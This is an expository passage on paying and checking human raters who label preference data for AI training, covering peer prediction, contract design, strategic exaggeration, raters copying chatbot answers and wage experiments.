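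Liu and colleagues estimate how many expert-checked labels are needed on four real preference datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and Skywork. They calculate a lower bound on the error of any test, even one that knows the true $p$ for every pair. On the first three datasets, reducing the combined error to a reasonable level takes between 100 and 500 checked labels per rater, because most pairs are close. Skywork, a curated set with mostly clear winners, needs far fewer. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would therefore need a few hundred of them checked every week. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

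These figures are lower than the 5,000 in the illustration because they are minimums for an ideal test, and because the paper compares careless raters with a perfect one instead of one at 95%. They measure how close the two answers in each pair are, and don't include any actual rater's η. The preference probabilities come from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, and from GPT-4's scores of the answers for UltraFeedback.

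### Inferring accuracy from overlapping labels

A much older method needs neither an expert nor repeats, but it requires several raters to label the same items. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often each person contributing to a patient's record makes errors when nobody has the patient's true response.

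Raters can be graded without an answer key by how often they agree with each other, and three raters are enough in a simple case. Suppose each item has two possible answers, one of them right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Suppose also that raters make mistakes independently. Ann and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ann and Cat on 58%, and Ben and Cat on 56%. If a rater is right with probability $a$, let $x = 2a - 1$, so $x$ is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters then agree with probability $(1 + x_1 x_2)/2$. The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, and the only positive values of $x$ that fit are 0.8 for Ann, 0.6 for Ben and 0.2 for Cat. Ann is therefore right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cat 60%.

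With many raters and uneven overlap, Dawid and Skene's procedure gets there by repetition:

1. Make a rough guess at the right answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if those guesses were true. The full method keeps separate rates for each right answer, so it can pick up a rater who does well when the first answer is better and badly when the second one is.
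3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right. If Ann picks A while Ben and Cat pick B, the odds on A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5, so A is right with probability 60% even though it lost the vote.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, counting this item as 0.6 of a success for Ann and 0.4 for each of the others, and stop when the numbers settle.

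Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", but its accuracy depends on the assumption that raters' errors are independent. Suppose two raters like Ruth always choose the better-written proof, a mathematician always chooses the correct one, and the better-written proof is correct 70% of the time. The first two agree with each other on every pair, and each agrees with the mathematician on 70%. The same arithmetic then gives accuracies of 100% for the first two and 70% for the mathematician, the reverse of their true accuracies.

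The method also presupposes a right answer. On the condolence letters it would count a minority taste as a string of mistakes.

### Paying for agreement with other raters

Peer prediction pays raters based on how their labels compare with other raters' labels for the same items. Simply paying them for matching fails because it can reward a rater for hiding a fault she found, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Their example concerns product reviews, but the same numbers can be applied to AI outputs. Suppose half of all answers are sound and half are flawed, and a rater finds no fault with 85% of the sound ones and 45% of the flawed ones. A rater who finds a fault should conclude that the answer is probably flawed, but there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will find no fault. If her pay depends on matching, she does better to report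 no fault.

Under Miller and colleagues' method, the lab pays a rater based on what her report implies about the next rater's. If she reports a fault, the lab calculates a 54% probability that the next rater will find no fault. If she reports none, it calculates 71%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what the next rater reported. A rater who has found a fault expects a score of −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she hides it, so she expects to earn more by reporting it. The lab can add a constant to make the payments positive, and scale them up enough to make reading the answer worth the effort.

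The calculation holds only if the other raters are honest. If everyone reports "no fault" without reading, each of them scores −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers played a very simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better, whereas workers with no incentive to tell the truth often told it anyway. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the result is weak evidence about whether such payments would make raters read.

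Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose a payment rule that doesn't reward blind agreement. On each shared item, a rater earns 1 for matching a randomly chosen peer and 0 otherwise, minus the rate at which the two would match by chance, which the lab estimates from their answers to other items. If everybody always clicks the first answer, they always match, but the chance rate is also 100%, so they earn nothing. If two careful raters are each right 90% of the time and the two possible answers are equally likely to be right, the raters match 82% of the time against a chance rate of 50%, and each earns 0.32 per item on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if raters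 differ in ability and the lab doesn't know who is good.

The scheme also pays for skill to some extent, since a careful rater who is right 70% of the time earns 0.16 with the same peer. But the proof requires that any rater who makes an effort is right at least half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose to ensure this by testing raters beforehand, so they assume that the problem of hidden skill has already been solved.

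The chance rate makes sense only if the items are interchangeable, and preference comparisons are not, because a rater who learns that A beats B and B beats C has reason to expect that A beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses this link. In outline, a rater who says that A beats B earns a bonus if another rater says that C beats B, and pays a penalty if a third says that C beats A. If A is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so an honest report earns money on average. The Bradley-Terry model that labs use for reward models meets the conditions of the paper's proof.

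All these schemes assume that an honest rater expects her peers to agree with her more often than chance would predict. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), which proposes paying raters for each pairwise comparison on which they agree with a peer, requires that a truthful comparison be more likely to match a peer's than to differ from it, even given everything the rater privately knows. This condition fails for an expert among novices. A mathematician who sees the gap in the polished proof also knows that most of her peers will miss it, so she earns more by picking the wrong proof. Such a scheme would work better in a pool of raters who had all passed a hard test than in a pool open to anyone.

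One version of peer prediction would drive away weak raters by itself. Miller and colleagues show how to balance the budget by having each rater fund another's payment. A rater who knows that her judgments are less precise than the others' then expects to lose money. But the scheme would also drive away raters the lab wants to keep, because once the weakest leave, the next weakest are below average and expect to lose, and so on. The lab would have to add a base payment to stop the process at the level of skill it wants.

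### A bonus for passing, or a little for each match

Once a lab can measure a rater's care, it has to decide how pay should depend on that measure. Liu and colleagues treat this as a game in which the lab announces a contract and the rater then chooses her level of care, η. The effort she must make rises with η at an increasing rate, and she dislikes risk. Their benchmark is what the lab would earn if it could observe η and pay for it directly.

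They compare two contracts. A binary contract pays a base rate plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes a check, such as being consistent on 85 of 100 repeated pairs. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks she passes. Any contract based on a limited number of checks has some luck in it, and a rater who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. This compensation is, approximately, the lab's shortfall from the benchmark. If $n$ is the number of checks and $I$ is the information in each one, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

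$$\frac{1}{I\,n} \;\text{ (linear)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \;\text{ (binary)}$$

Going from 100 to 1,000 checks therefore cuts the shortfall tenfold under a linear contract but only about fourfold under a bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

The bonus does worse because the rater responds to the extra checks. Suppose the lab uses 1,000 repeated pairs, δ is 0.1, and the pass mark is 860 matches. A rater with η = 0.95 is almost certain to pass. If she lowers η to 0.85, she still passes about 99% of the time, so the extra effort earns her almost nothing. At 0.82 her chance falls to about 81%, and she stops lowering η somewhere around there. To hold her at 0.95, the lab must raise the pass mark close to the expected number of matches at that η, and then careful raters sometimes fail through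 bad luck. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for a wide class of checks. The randomness in the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of checks if raters did not adjust, but because they do, it shrinks only at the slow rate of the binary contract. The paper also argues that golden questions should look like ordinary work, and a small trial on Prolific supports this.

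A linear contract gives the rater no such chance to slack, since every lapse lowers her pay by the same amount however well she has done so far. If she were risk-neutral, a single check would be enough for the lab to reach the benchmark.

The quality of the check enters through

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

where $c$ is $\bar c$ for expert checks and 1 − δ for repeated pairs. At η = 0.95, $I$ is about 0.1 for the expert checks in the earlier illustration and about 3.0 for the repeats, so one repeated pair does as much for the contract as 31 expert checks.

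These rates of improvement can mislead about how much is at stake. In the paper's numerical example, the benchmark is worth about 0.30 to the lab, in arbitrary units. With 100 repeated pairs, the linear contract falls short of that by roughly 0.0001. A much cruder bonus scheme, with no base pay and only 30 combinations of bonus and pass mark, still yields 0.286. The best of the 30 gets raters to an η of only about 0.82, compared with 0.94 at the benchmark, but the lab saves on pay. Liu and colleagues also simulate a lab that doesn't know how raters will respond and has to find the best combination by trial and error. Over the last 200 of 1,500 rounds, it earns 99.6% of what the best combination would yield.

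The rates do not show a practical drawback of the linear contract, which is that it has to be steep to give enough incentive at the top without overpaying, so pay falls quickly as performance drops. In the same example, a rater at the target level earns about 0.17, and a coin-flipper would owe the lab about 0.21. Platforms that cannot charge their raters would have to flatten the line or pay everyone more.

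Paying for accuracy also motivates raters less when an AI fills in a label before they see the item. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on Bastani and Cachon's finding that the cost of getting any effort this way grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose a careful check costs the rater 50 cents' worth of effort and always catches an error. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the check changes the outcome on one item in ten, so the lab must pay $5 per correct label to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the lab must pay $50, nearly all of it for labels the AI had already got right. The paper proposes a payment rule that keeps effort above zero at a finite cost because it does not depend on observed accuracy alone.

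### The consistent rater who is wrong

All of these contracts address hidden effort. A rater who always picks the longer answer would give matching labels on every repeated pair. With δ = 0.1, the self-consistency formula gives her an η of 1.11, which the paper's estimator rounds down to 1, so she would collect the full payment under either contract. Swapping the left and right answers on the second showing would expose a rater who always clicks the left one, but not one who always picks the longer answer. Ruth would also score very well.

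An expert check would catch them eventually, but the problem would look like carelessness. The agreement rate depends only on the product of $\bar c$ and η, so a careful rater whose judgment differs from the expert's can have the same agreement rate as a careless rater who shares the expert's judgment.

A common way to let raters differ in skill is to give each one a reliability parameter β, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes. In the Bradley-Terry formula, β multiplies both scores, so rater $j$ prefers A with probability

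$$\frac{e^{\beta_j r_A}}{e^{\beta_j r_A} + e^{\beta_j r_B}}$$

A lab can use estimates of β to send difficult comparisons to the raters most likely to get them right. But β only describes how much random error a rater makes. If A deserves the higher score, a rater with β = 1 picks it more often than not, and one with β = 0 picks it half the time. A rater would pick B most of the time only if her β were negative, and then she would tend to pick the worse answer in every pair. That doesn't describe Ruth, who is right when the better-written answer is also the correct one. To represent her, the lab needs a model in which raters can use different scores, and some outside evidence about whose scores are right.

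A minimal extension adds one number to the model of Liu and colleagues. Let $s$ be the probability that a rater gets a golden question right when she is careful. Her expected score on golden questions is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(s - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

while her self-consistency still depends on η and δ alone. Together the two measures separate skill from effort. Suppose Ruth has η = 0.95 but $s$ = 0.55, because polish points to the right proof slightly more often than not, and Carl has $s$ = 0.95 but bothers to read only one pair in five.

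| | Golden questions | Repeated pairs (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: careful, cannot judge proofs | 55% | 93% |
| Carl: can judge proofs, seldom reads | 59% | 59% |

Ruth and Carl look equally bad on golden questions alone, but the lab can see from the repeats that Ruth should be rating something else and Carl needs a different contract.

This works only if the golden questions test the relevant skill, so the proofs must include some that are polished and wrong. A lab that cannot write such questions may be able to use answers from two models of known quality. *Users as Annotators* (2025) has a stronger and a weaker model answer the same prompt, and judges people by how often they prefer the stronger model's answer. The method was designed for unvetted users and needs no agreed answer to any prompt. But it would pass the rater who likes long answers if the stronger model also writes longer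 ones.

On questions of taste, no such evidence exists, and a lab that drops raters who disagree with its experts is choosing whose taste to train on. Rawat (2026) similarly argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that pooling many people's comparisons does not yield a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on whom the lab sampled and how it combined their answers.

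The model of pay would also have to change. Liu and colleagues assume one kind of rater, whose outside option the lab knows, so nobody unsuitable applies. With several kinds, a contract also affects who applies, and the best contract for effort can be bad for selection. The bonus contract in the last section attracted only the skilled rater because its pass mark kept the unskilled one out, though the pass mark also tempts a skilled rater to slack off. A linear contract that pays nothing for a score of zero and gives the skilled rater the same $40.40 an hour would give the unskilled one about $26.90. That is more than the $12 she could earn elsewhere, so she would take the job.

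A lab could split the two tasks, admitting raters with a hard test and a pass mark, then using linear pay on repeated pairs. Neither part would be enough on its own. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit David Evans of Udacity, an online education company, with observing that students who grade carefully on a screening assignment may stop doing so once they qualify.

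## Theory: raters who shade their answers or hand the work to an AI

Ruth gives bad labels because she cannot judge the answers, and Carl because he does not read them. A rater can also read carefully, judge well and then submit something other than her judgment. The mathematician in the last section did this for pay. She picked the wrong proof because she expected the peers who checked her work to miss the gap in it. A rater with strong tastes has a reason to overstate them, since that might pull the finished model toward her preferences. A rater who only wants to finish can give the question to a chatbot and submit its answer.

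### Guessing what the checker will say

Guessing the expected answer does little harm on questions with right answers, as long as the checker is right. On matters of taste, it distorts the labels even when everybody guesses correctly. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the first of two condolence letters, and the vendor pays raters for agreeing with an expert or with each other. A rater who prefers the second letter still earns more on average by picking the first. Honest labels would favour the first letter 60 to 40, a score gap of 0.41 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If half the raters submit the popular choice regardless of their own preference, the first letter wins 80% of the time and the gap grows to 1.39. The reward model then learns a stronger consensus than readers actually have, whereas Carl's coin flips make two answers look closer than they are.

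Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model a rater who chooses both how much effort to put into a comparison and whether to report truthfully. They list three properties that a payment scheme should have:

- *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility.* In an uninformed equilibrium, everybody answers without reading and nobody gains by being the only one to read. A good scheme should rule this out.
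- *Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility*, in a version with a parameter ω. In the standard meaning of the term, a rater who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest herself.
- *Effort competitiveness.* Going by the name, this requires that working hard pays well enough to compete with slacking.

The first property is hard to achieve. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays nothing to raters who all click the first answer, but a rater who starts reading while the others click also earns nothing, so no rater gains by being the first to stop clicking blindly. Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties, so it remains open whether any scheme can combine them.

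Payment schemes also tend to rely on the lab knowing how accurate its raters are. Suppose the lab pays for each match with a peer, both answers are equally likely to be right, and reading takes effort that a rater values at 16 cents. A rater who is right 90% of the time after reading matches an equally accurate peer 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so the lab must pay at least 50 cents per match to make reading worthwhile. If the peer is right only 60% of the time, the rater matches 58% of the time by reading, and the lab must pay at least $2 per match.

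*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a buyer who starts out knowing no rater's skill and never learns the right labels, though raters may know their own skill. If a lab starts by paying 50 cents and its raters turn out to be weak, they have a reason to guess, and their guesses corrupt the data the lab needs to estimate their accuracy. The proposed method starts with payments high enough to make honesty worthwhile under every pattern of accuracy the lab considers possible. As labels accumulate, the lab can rule out more patterns and cut the payments, from $2 towards 50 cents in the example.

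Han and colleagues prove that raters stay honest with high probability. Compared with a lab that knew its raters from the start, the lab overspends by an amount that grows roughly with the number of raters times the square root of the number of tasks. With a hundred times as many tasks, it overspends about ten times as much in total, or a tenth as much per task. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

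The proof assumes that raters care only about the current task. A rater who thinks ahead can see that accurate labels bring the pay rate down from $2 to 50 cents, which gives her a reason to label less accurately than she can. In a pool of thousands, one rater's labels hardly affect the rate, so this matters mainly in small groups of specialists.

The proof also assumes that raters care only about their average pay. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that a rater whose benefit is not proportional to her score, such as one who gets a bonus for reaching a threshold, may do better by lying. They observe that no existing peer-prediction scheme avoids this problem without strong assumptions. Converting scores into win-or-lose lotteries does avoid it, but often makes the scores less sensitive to the quality of the work.

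The motive for shading answers that best fits paid raters is wanting to match the answer they expect the checker to give. They need only care about getting paid, not about the model, and any lab that pays or dismisses raters by their agreement rate gives them this incentive.

### Overstating a preference

When a lab averages raters' opinions, a rater who cares about the result can move it closer to their own view by exaggerating. Suppose Olga and Idris each state the probability that readers would prefer answer A. If Olga gives her true estimate of 60% and Idris says 20%, the average is 40%. If Olga says 100% instead, the average is 60%, which matches her true estimate. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compare this to the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain so that their forecast has more influence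 on a combined prediction.

Hao and Duan's remedy is to weight raters by their records. After each round, the lab learns which answers customers preferred, works out each rater's average squared error, and multiplies her weight by 1 minus a small multiple of that error. Exaggerating raises a rater's expected squared error. If Olga believes that A will win 70% of the time, saying 70% gives her an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while saying 100% gives her 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, the multiple that Hao and Duan recommend is about 0.12, and Olga ends up with about three times as much weight if she is honest as if she exaggerates. They also simulated five raters, and the weights came to follow accuracy. But they generated the preferences at random, so the simulation tests only the algebra, not how people behave.

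Raters in this model want weight for its own sake, which is an odd motive for someone doing a job. The standard defence against exaggeration is to take the median opinion instead of the average. Hao and Duan prove that this fails under their assumption, because each rater wants her own number to be the median and all of them converge on the same arbitrary number. A more natural use of their formula would be to base pay on it, which would make it work like golden questions with customers supplying the answers.

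*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that raters care about how the finished model behaves. Its simplest example has two raters and two possible styles of answer. With Olga and Idris as the raters, she cares only about brevity and he cares only about warmth. The lab estimates each rater's preferences from the labels and picks the style with the higher total value.

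| | Balanced style | Terse style |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to Olga | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Idris | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if Olga pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Olga and Idris both label honestly, the lab picks the balanced style. If Olga labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, her labels make the balanced style look worthless to her, and the lab picks the terse one. Her value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Idris's falls from 0.5 to 0.

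One rater among many can do more damage than this. Suppose the answers Olga wants also contain many bullet points, which nobody cares about either way. If she claims to care a great deal about bullet points, she can outweigh everybody else, and the lab may train a model that is worth almost nothing to the others.

### The price of preventing exaggeration

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best choice. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all value one further answer at 0.99. The lab should pick the shared second choice, which is worth 99 in total. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting, if three or more options can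 win, the only rule that nobody can manipulate is to let one fixed voter decide. Adding an element of chance helps little. A strategyproof method therefore ends up with somebody's favourite, worth about 1 in total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this worst case by assuming that the lab can adjust each quality of the model separately. The lab can then estimate how much weight each rater puts on each quality and train towards the median weights. Suppose three raters put weights of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 on warmth. Training towards the average, 0.13, would make the model a little warmer. If the rater who dislikes warmth exaggerated her weight to −5, the average would fall to −1.47 and the model would become cold. The median is 0.1 in both cases, and she can move it only by pretending to like warmth, which would make the model worse for her.

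The lab can only estimate these weights from a limited number of labels, so the protection is approximate. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of labels she gives, provided that those labels cover every kind of model that might result. The bound on lost quality includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from each. If the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many labels to keep that term constant, so the lab needs eight times as many in total. The guarantee is therefore weak for a lab that collects only a few labels from each of thousands of people.

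The assumption that qualities can be adjusted separately also fails in the example of Olga and Idris, where the only brief style available is also cold. Taking the median limits the influence of experts as well as exaggerators. If two raters like Ruth put no weight on whether a proof is correct and a mathematician puts a great deal on it, the median weight is zero.

Payments could do the same job. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that a lab can make honest reports optimal for every rater by imposing suitable costs on them, and mentions taxes and negative payments as ways to do this. Many such schemes borrow a principle from auctions and charge each person for the loss that her report causes the others. Olga's lie leaves Idris 0.5 worse off, so she would end up with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, less than the 0.5 she gets by being honest.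 But raters would probably soon leave a vendor that charged them for their opinions.

### How far ordinary labels allow exaggeration

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this rewards exaggeration if raters choose with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose Olga's true score for A is 1 point higher than for B, so she picks A 73% of the time. She supplies a tenth of the labels, and the other raters pick A 40% of the time. A wins 43.3% of the pooled comparisons if she answers honestly and 46% if she always picks A. Under their assumptions, a larger overstatement always helps her a little more.

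Whether this counts as lying depends on what the 73% means. Picking A every time overstates Olga's preference if she really wavers between the answers, but it is honest if she has a settled preference for A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when all raters always pick the answer they prefer, pooled RLHF amounts to a vote on each comparison, and nobody gains by misreporting. Raters who can only answer "A" or "B" can't exaggerate further, but they could on a five- or eight-point scale. Labs that reduce those scales to two options before training, as Lambert describes, therefore also limit exaggeration.

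Voting ignores how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose nine people prefer A by 1 point each, and a tenth prefers B by 10 points. B is better overall, but a model trained on their votes gives A 90% of the time, which produces slightly less total benefit than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from a method of this kind has no upper limit in the worst case. When they calculated the loss for real choices in four areas, including comparisons of chatbot answers by 2,387 people, it was only a limited share of the achievable benefit. They did not find strong minorities facing indifferent majorities in those data.

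A paid rater has little reason to exaggerate in order to change the model. If Olga supplies 1,000 labels out of a million, switching from 73% to 100% moves the pooled share for A by less than 0.03 percentage points, and she very often doesn't know which company's model she is training. In another version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues say misreporting is not a major issue for present chatbots, but expect it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions. Misreporting could matter sooner where a few specialists supply all the labels on a subject, or where one person writes the rubric used to grade thousands of answers. Sabotage by someone who wants the model to fail is a separate problem, which researchers usually treat as corrupted data rather than as a question of incentives.

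### Handing in an AI's answer

Raters who copy from a chatbot can defeat most of the checks in the last section. If the chatbot gives the same answer each time, its users are perfectly consistent on repeated pairs and agree with each other. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two careful raters who are each right 90% of the time earn 0.32 per item. Two raters who copy the same chatbot always match, and if it picks each answer equally often, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The proof that honest work pays best applies only when raters have no common source to copy from.

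Paying for accuracy fails more gradually, as the AI whose answers the raters check improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* shows how fast the cost rises when raters choose how much effort to make. In the simplest version, a rater's effort e, a number from 0 to 1, is also her chance of catching an error, and it costs her e²/2, which can be read as dollars. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the lab pays R for each correct label, effort raises her expected pay by p × R × e. She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, at e = pR. To get her to catch 80% of errors, the lab must therefore pay 0.8/p for each correct label.

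The proposed remedy is to hide audit items in the work, where the lab knows the right answer and the AI's answer is wrong. The rater earns a bonus b for each audit item she gets right. If a share s of the items are audits, she chooses e = s × b, regardless of the AI's accuracy. With audits on 5% of items and a bonus of $16, she again catches 80% of errors and earns an average of 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = $0.64 per label.

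| AI's error rate | Average pay per label if the lab pays for accuracy | Average pay per label with hidden audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.84 | $0.64 |
| 1% | $79.84 | $0.64 |
| 0.1% | $799.84 | $0.64 |

These figures exclude any base pay and the cost of making the audit items. The model rules out negative pay, so a lab that pays for accuracy cannot recover what it spends on labels that the AI had already got right. Golden questions drawn at random from the work do not help, because the AI is right on nearly all of them and a rater who accepts every suggestion passes.

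The paper proves that the cost of any payment rule based only on accuracy, including agreement with other raters, keeps rising as the AI improves. For rules that pay a fixed amount per correct label, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For accuracy-based rules in general, with raters who don't mind risk, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, which triples as the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%. Better-designed rules might therefore cost much less than the middle column shows.

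A lab can make audit items by altering correct AI answers or by reusing genuine mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in bulk but may not resemble real mistakes. Genuine mistakes are harder to spot without doing the work, but the lab has to collect enough of them first. In simulations, combining audits with careful selection of the items sent to people gave equally precise estimates for about 80% less money on a survey of American voters and about 70% less on protein data. The simulations assumed that raters respond to pay exactly as the formula predicts, so these savings depend on the formula being right.

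The formula also assumes that all raters are equally able and that anyone who tries hard enough catches every error, which isn't true of Ruth. If her best effort caught only one error in ten, the same bonus would earn her less than a cent per label, compared with 64 cents for a skilled rater. With low base pay, hidden audits would therefore discourage lazy raters and also unskilled raters who know they are unskilled. On questions of taste, where there is no wrong answer to plant, a lab can plant a careless one, such as a condolence letter that gets the dead person's name wrong. That would check whether the rater had read the letters, but not whether her preference was her own.

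Hidden audits work best when the lab supplies the AI's answer and can put errors into it. When a rater secretly consults her own chatbot, the lab can't plant errors in its answers and has to find items that the chatbot gets wrong. If the chatbot errs on 1% of items, experts must check about 100 to find one, and at 0.1% they must check about 1,000. The lab can use each item on many raters until they tell each other about it, but each new item costs more to find as AI improves. Finding these items therefore uses up part of what the lab saves on raters' pay by using hidden audits.

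## Experiments: whether pay and reputation change who does the work

The models in the last three sections assume that people know roughly how good they are at a job, and choose their work and pay scheme accordingly. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, tested this on 3,030 people typing up handwritten text on Prolific. When a firm changes how it pays, it usually changes both who works there and how hard they work, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Herbst's experiment measures each one separately.

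### Random offers and a surprise raise

The advertisement offered $1 for five minutes of typing, and workers learned only afterwards that they had taken part in an experiment. It had three steps:

1. Herbst assigned each worker at random to one of 18 groups. Workers in the control group earned 3 cents for each correctly typed sentence, on top of the $1. Workers in the other groups chose between that piece rate and a fixed sum. The fixed sum differed from group to group, from $0.10 to $1.75, which is $1.20 to $21 an hour.
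2. Just before the typing began, a random selection of those who had chosen a fixed sum learned that they would get $21 an hour instead.
3. Everyone typed for five minutes. Herbst valued the output at 3 cents a sentence and scaled it up to an hour.

People who accept $2 an hour may differ in skill from people who accept $15, but the difference in pay might also affect how hard they try. After the raise they all earn $21, so any systematic difference in their output has to come from differences between the people in the two groups.

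| Hourly offer | Output of those who accepted and then got $21 | Output of those who declined and kept the piece rate | Output of everyone in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | $8.12 | $8.12 |
| $1.20 to $3.00 | $5.65 | $8.53 | $7.99 |
| $3.60 to $9.60 | $6.93 | $8.81 | $7.92 |
| $10.80 or more | $7.47 | $8.86 | $7.77 |

Workers who had accepted the lowest offers produced 24% less than those who had accepted the highest, for the same pay. The true gap between people who would work for $2 and people who would work only for $15 is wider, because many who accepted $15 would also have accepted $2. Piece-rate workers showed the same pattern. Those who had turned down an hourly wage were faster than the control group, and those who had turned down a generous one were the fastest. When the hourly offer was 10% higher, the marginal workers it attracted, those just persuaded to accept,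 were more productive by 1.6% of the average.

Herbst measured effort by comparing randomly assigned groups, which had about the same mix of fast and slow typists and differed only in how many people took hourly pay. Average output was 35 cents lower in the groups with the best offers than in the control group. About 74% of workers accepted those offers, so those who moved to hourly pay each produced about 35/0.74 = 47 cents less on average. Herbst's estimate from all the offers together is 51 cents, or 6.4% of average output. It falls to 37 cents, with a standard error of 19, after adjusting for workers' backgrounds, so the effort effect is less certain than the skill effect. A higher hourly wage changed who accepted it, but a surprise raise made no detectable difference to output.

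The skill effect remained after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity, employment and the number of tasks a worker had completed on Prolific. Herbst concludes that screening before hiring cannot fully solve the problem. This seems too strong, because the adjustments used only the kind of information found in a profile. A two-minute typing test would probably have revealed much of what they missed.

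The low offers also show that people can choose badly. About 21% of workers accepted offers of $3 an hour or less, which is at most 25 cents for the five minutes. Those who did so and then got the raise typed about 16 sentences, which would have earned them about 38 cents on the piece rate, even with the average share of errors. Herbst lists dislike of risk, short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about one's own speed as possible reasons, but the experiment cannot separate them. In Dohmen and Falk (2011), *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting*, output was also higher under variable pay than under fixed pay, mainly because more productive people chose variable pay. But people who chose different schemes also differed in their willingness to take risks and in how they rated themselves against others. This supports the earlier worry that a golden-question bonus selects partly for confidence.

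Most of Herbst's workers would have given up some expected earnings for the certainty of a fixed wage. Herbst estimates that 59% would work for hourly pay if employers could see how productive each worker was, and that adverse selection reduces this to 54%. If employers could stop hourly workers from slacking, the figures would be 61% without adverse selection and 55% with it. (The paper's introduction compares 61% with 54%, which mixes the two cases.) Adverse selection causes a loss of 3 or 4 cents per hour of labour, so its effect here is mild compared with the collapse in Akerlof's market for used cars.

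Attracting more productive workers is a poor reason to raise pay. By Herbst's estimates, doubling the hourly offer raises the output of those who accept it by about 43 cents an hour, or 5% of the average. A firm that went from $5 to $10 an hour for this reason would spend $5 more an hour to gain about 43 cents of output.

### Sorting and effort in other jobs

The effects were much larger at Safelite, a windshield repairer. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44% when the company moved its fitters from hourly pay to piece rates. In the paper's introduction, reprinted in ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*, Lazear attributes about half of the gain to the average worker producing more. Some of the rest came from hiring more productive fitters, and possibly from the best ones quitting less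 often. The data cover about 3,000 workers over 19 months.

Lazear's effort effect of about 20% is three times what Herbst measured. Part of the difference must come from the job. Herbst's task lasted five minutes, too short for workers to get tired, and Prolific's clients can refuse to pay for poor work, so even the hourly workers had a reason to keep typing. Safelite also did not choose at random which fitters to move to piece rates, so Lazear's figure may include the effects of other changes at the firm.

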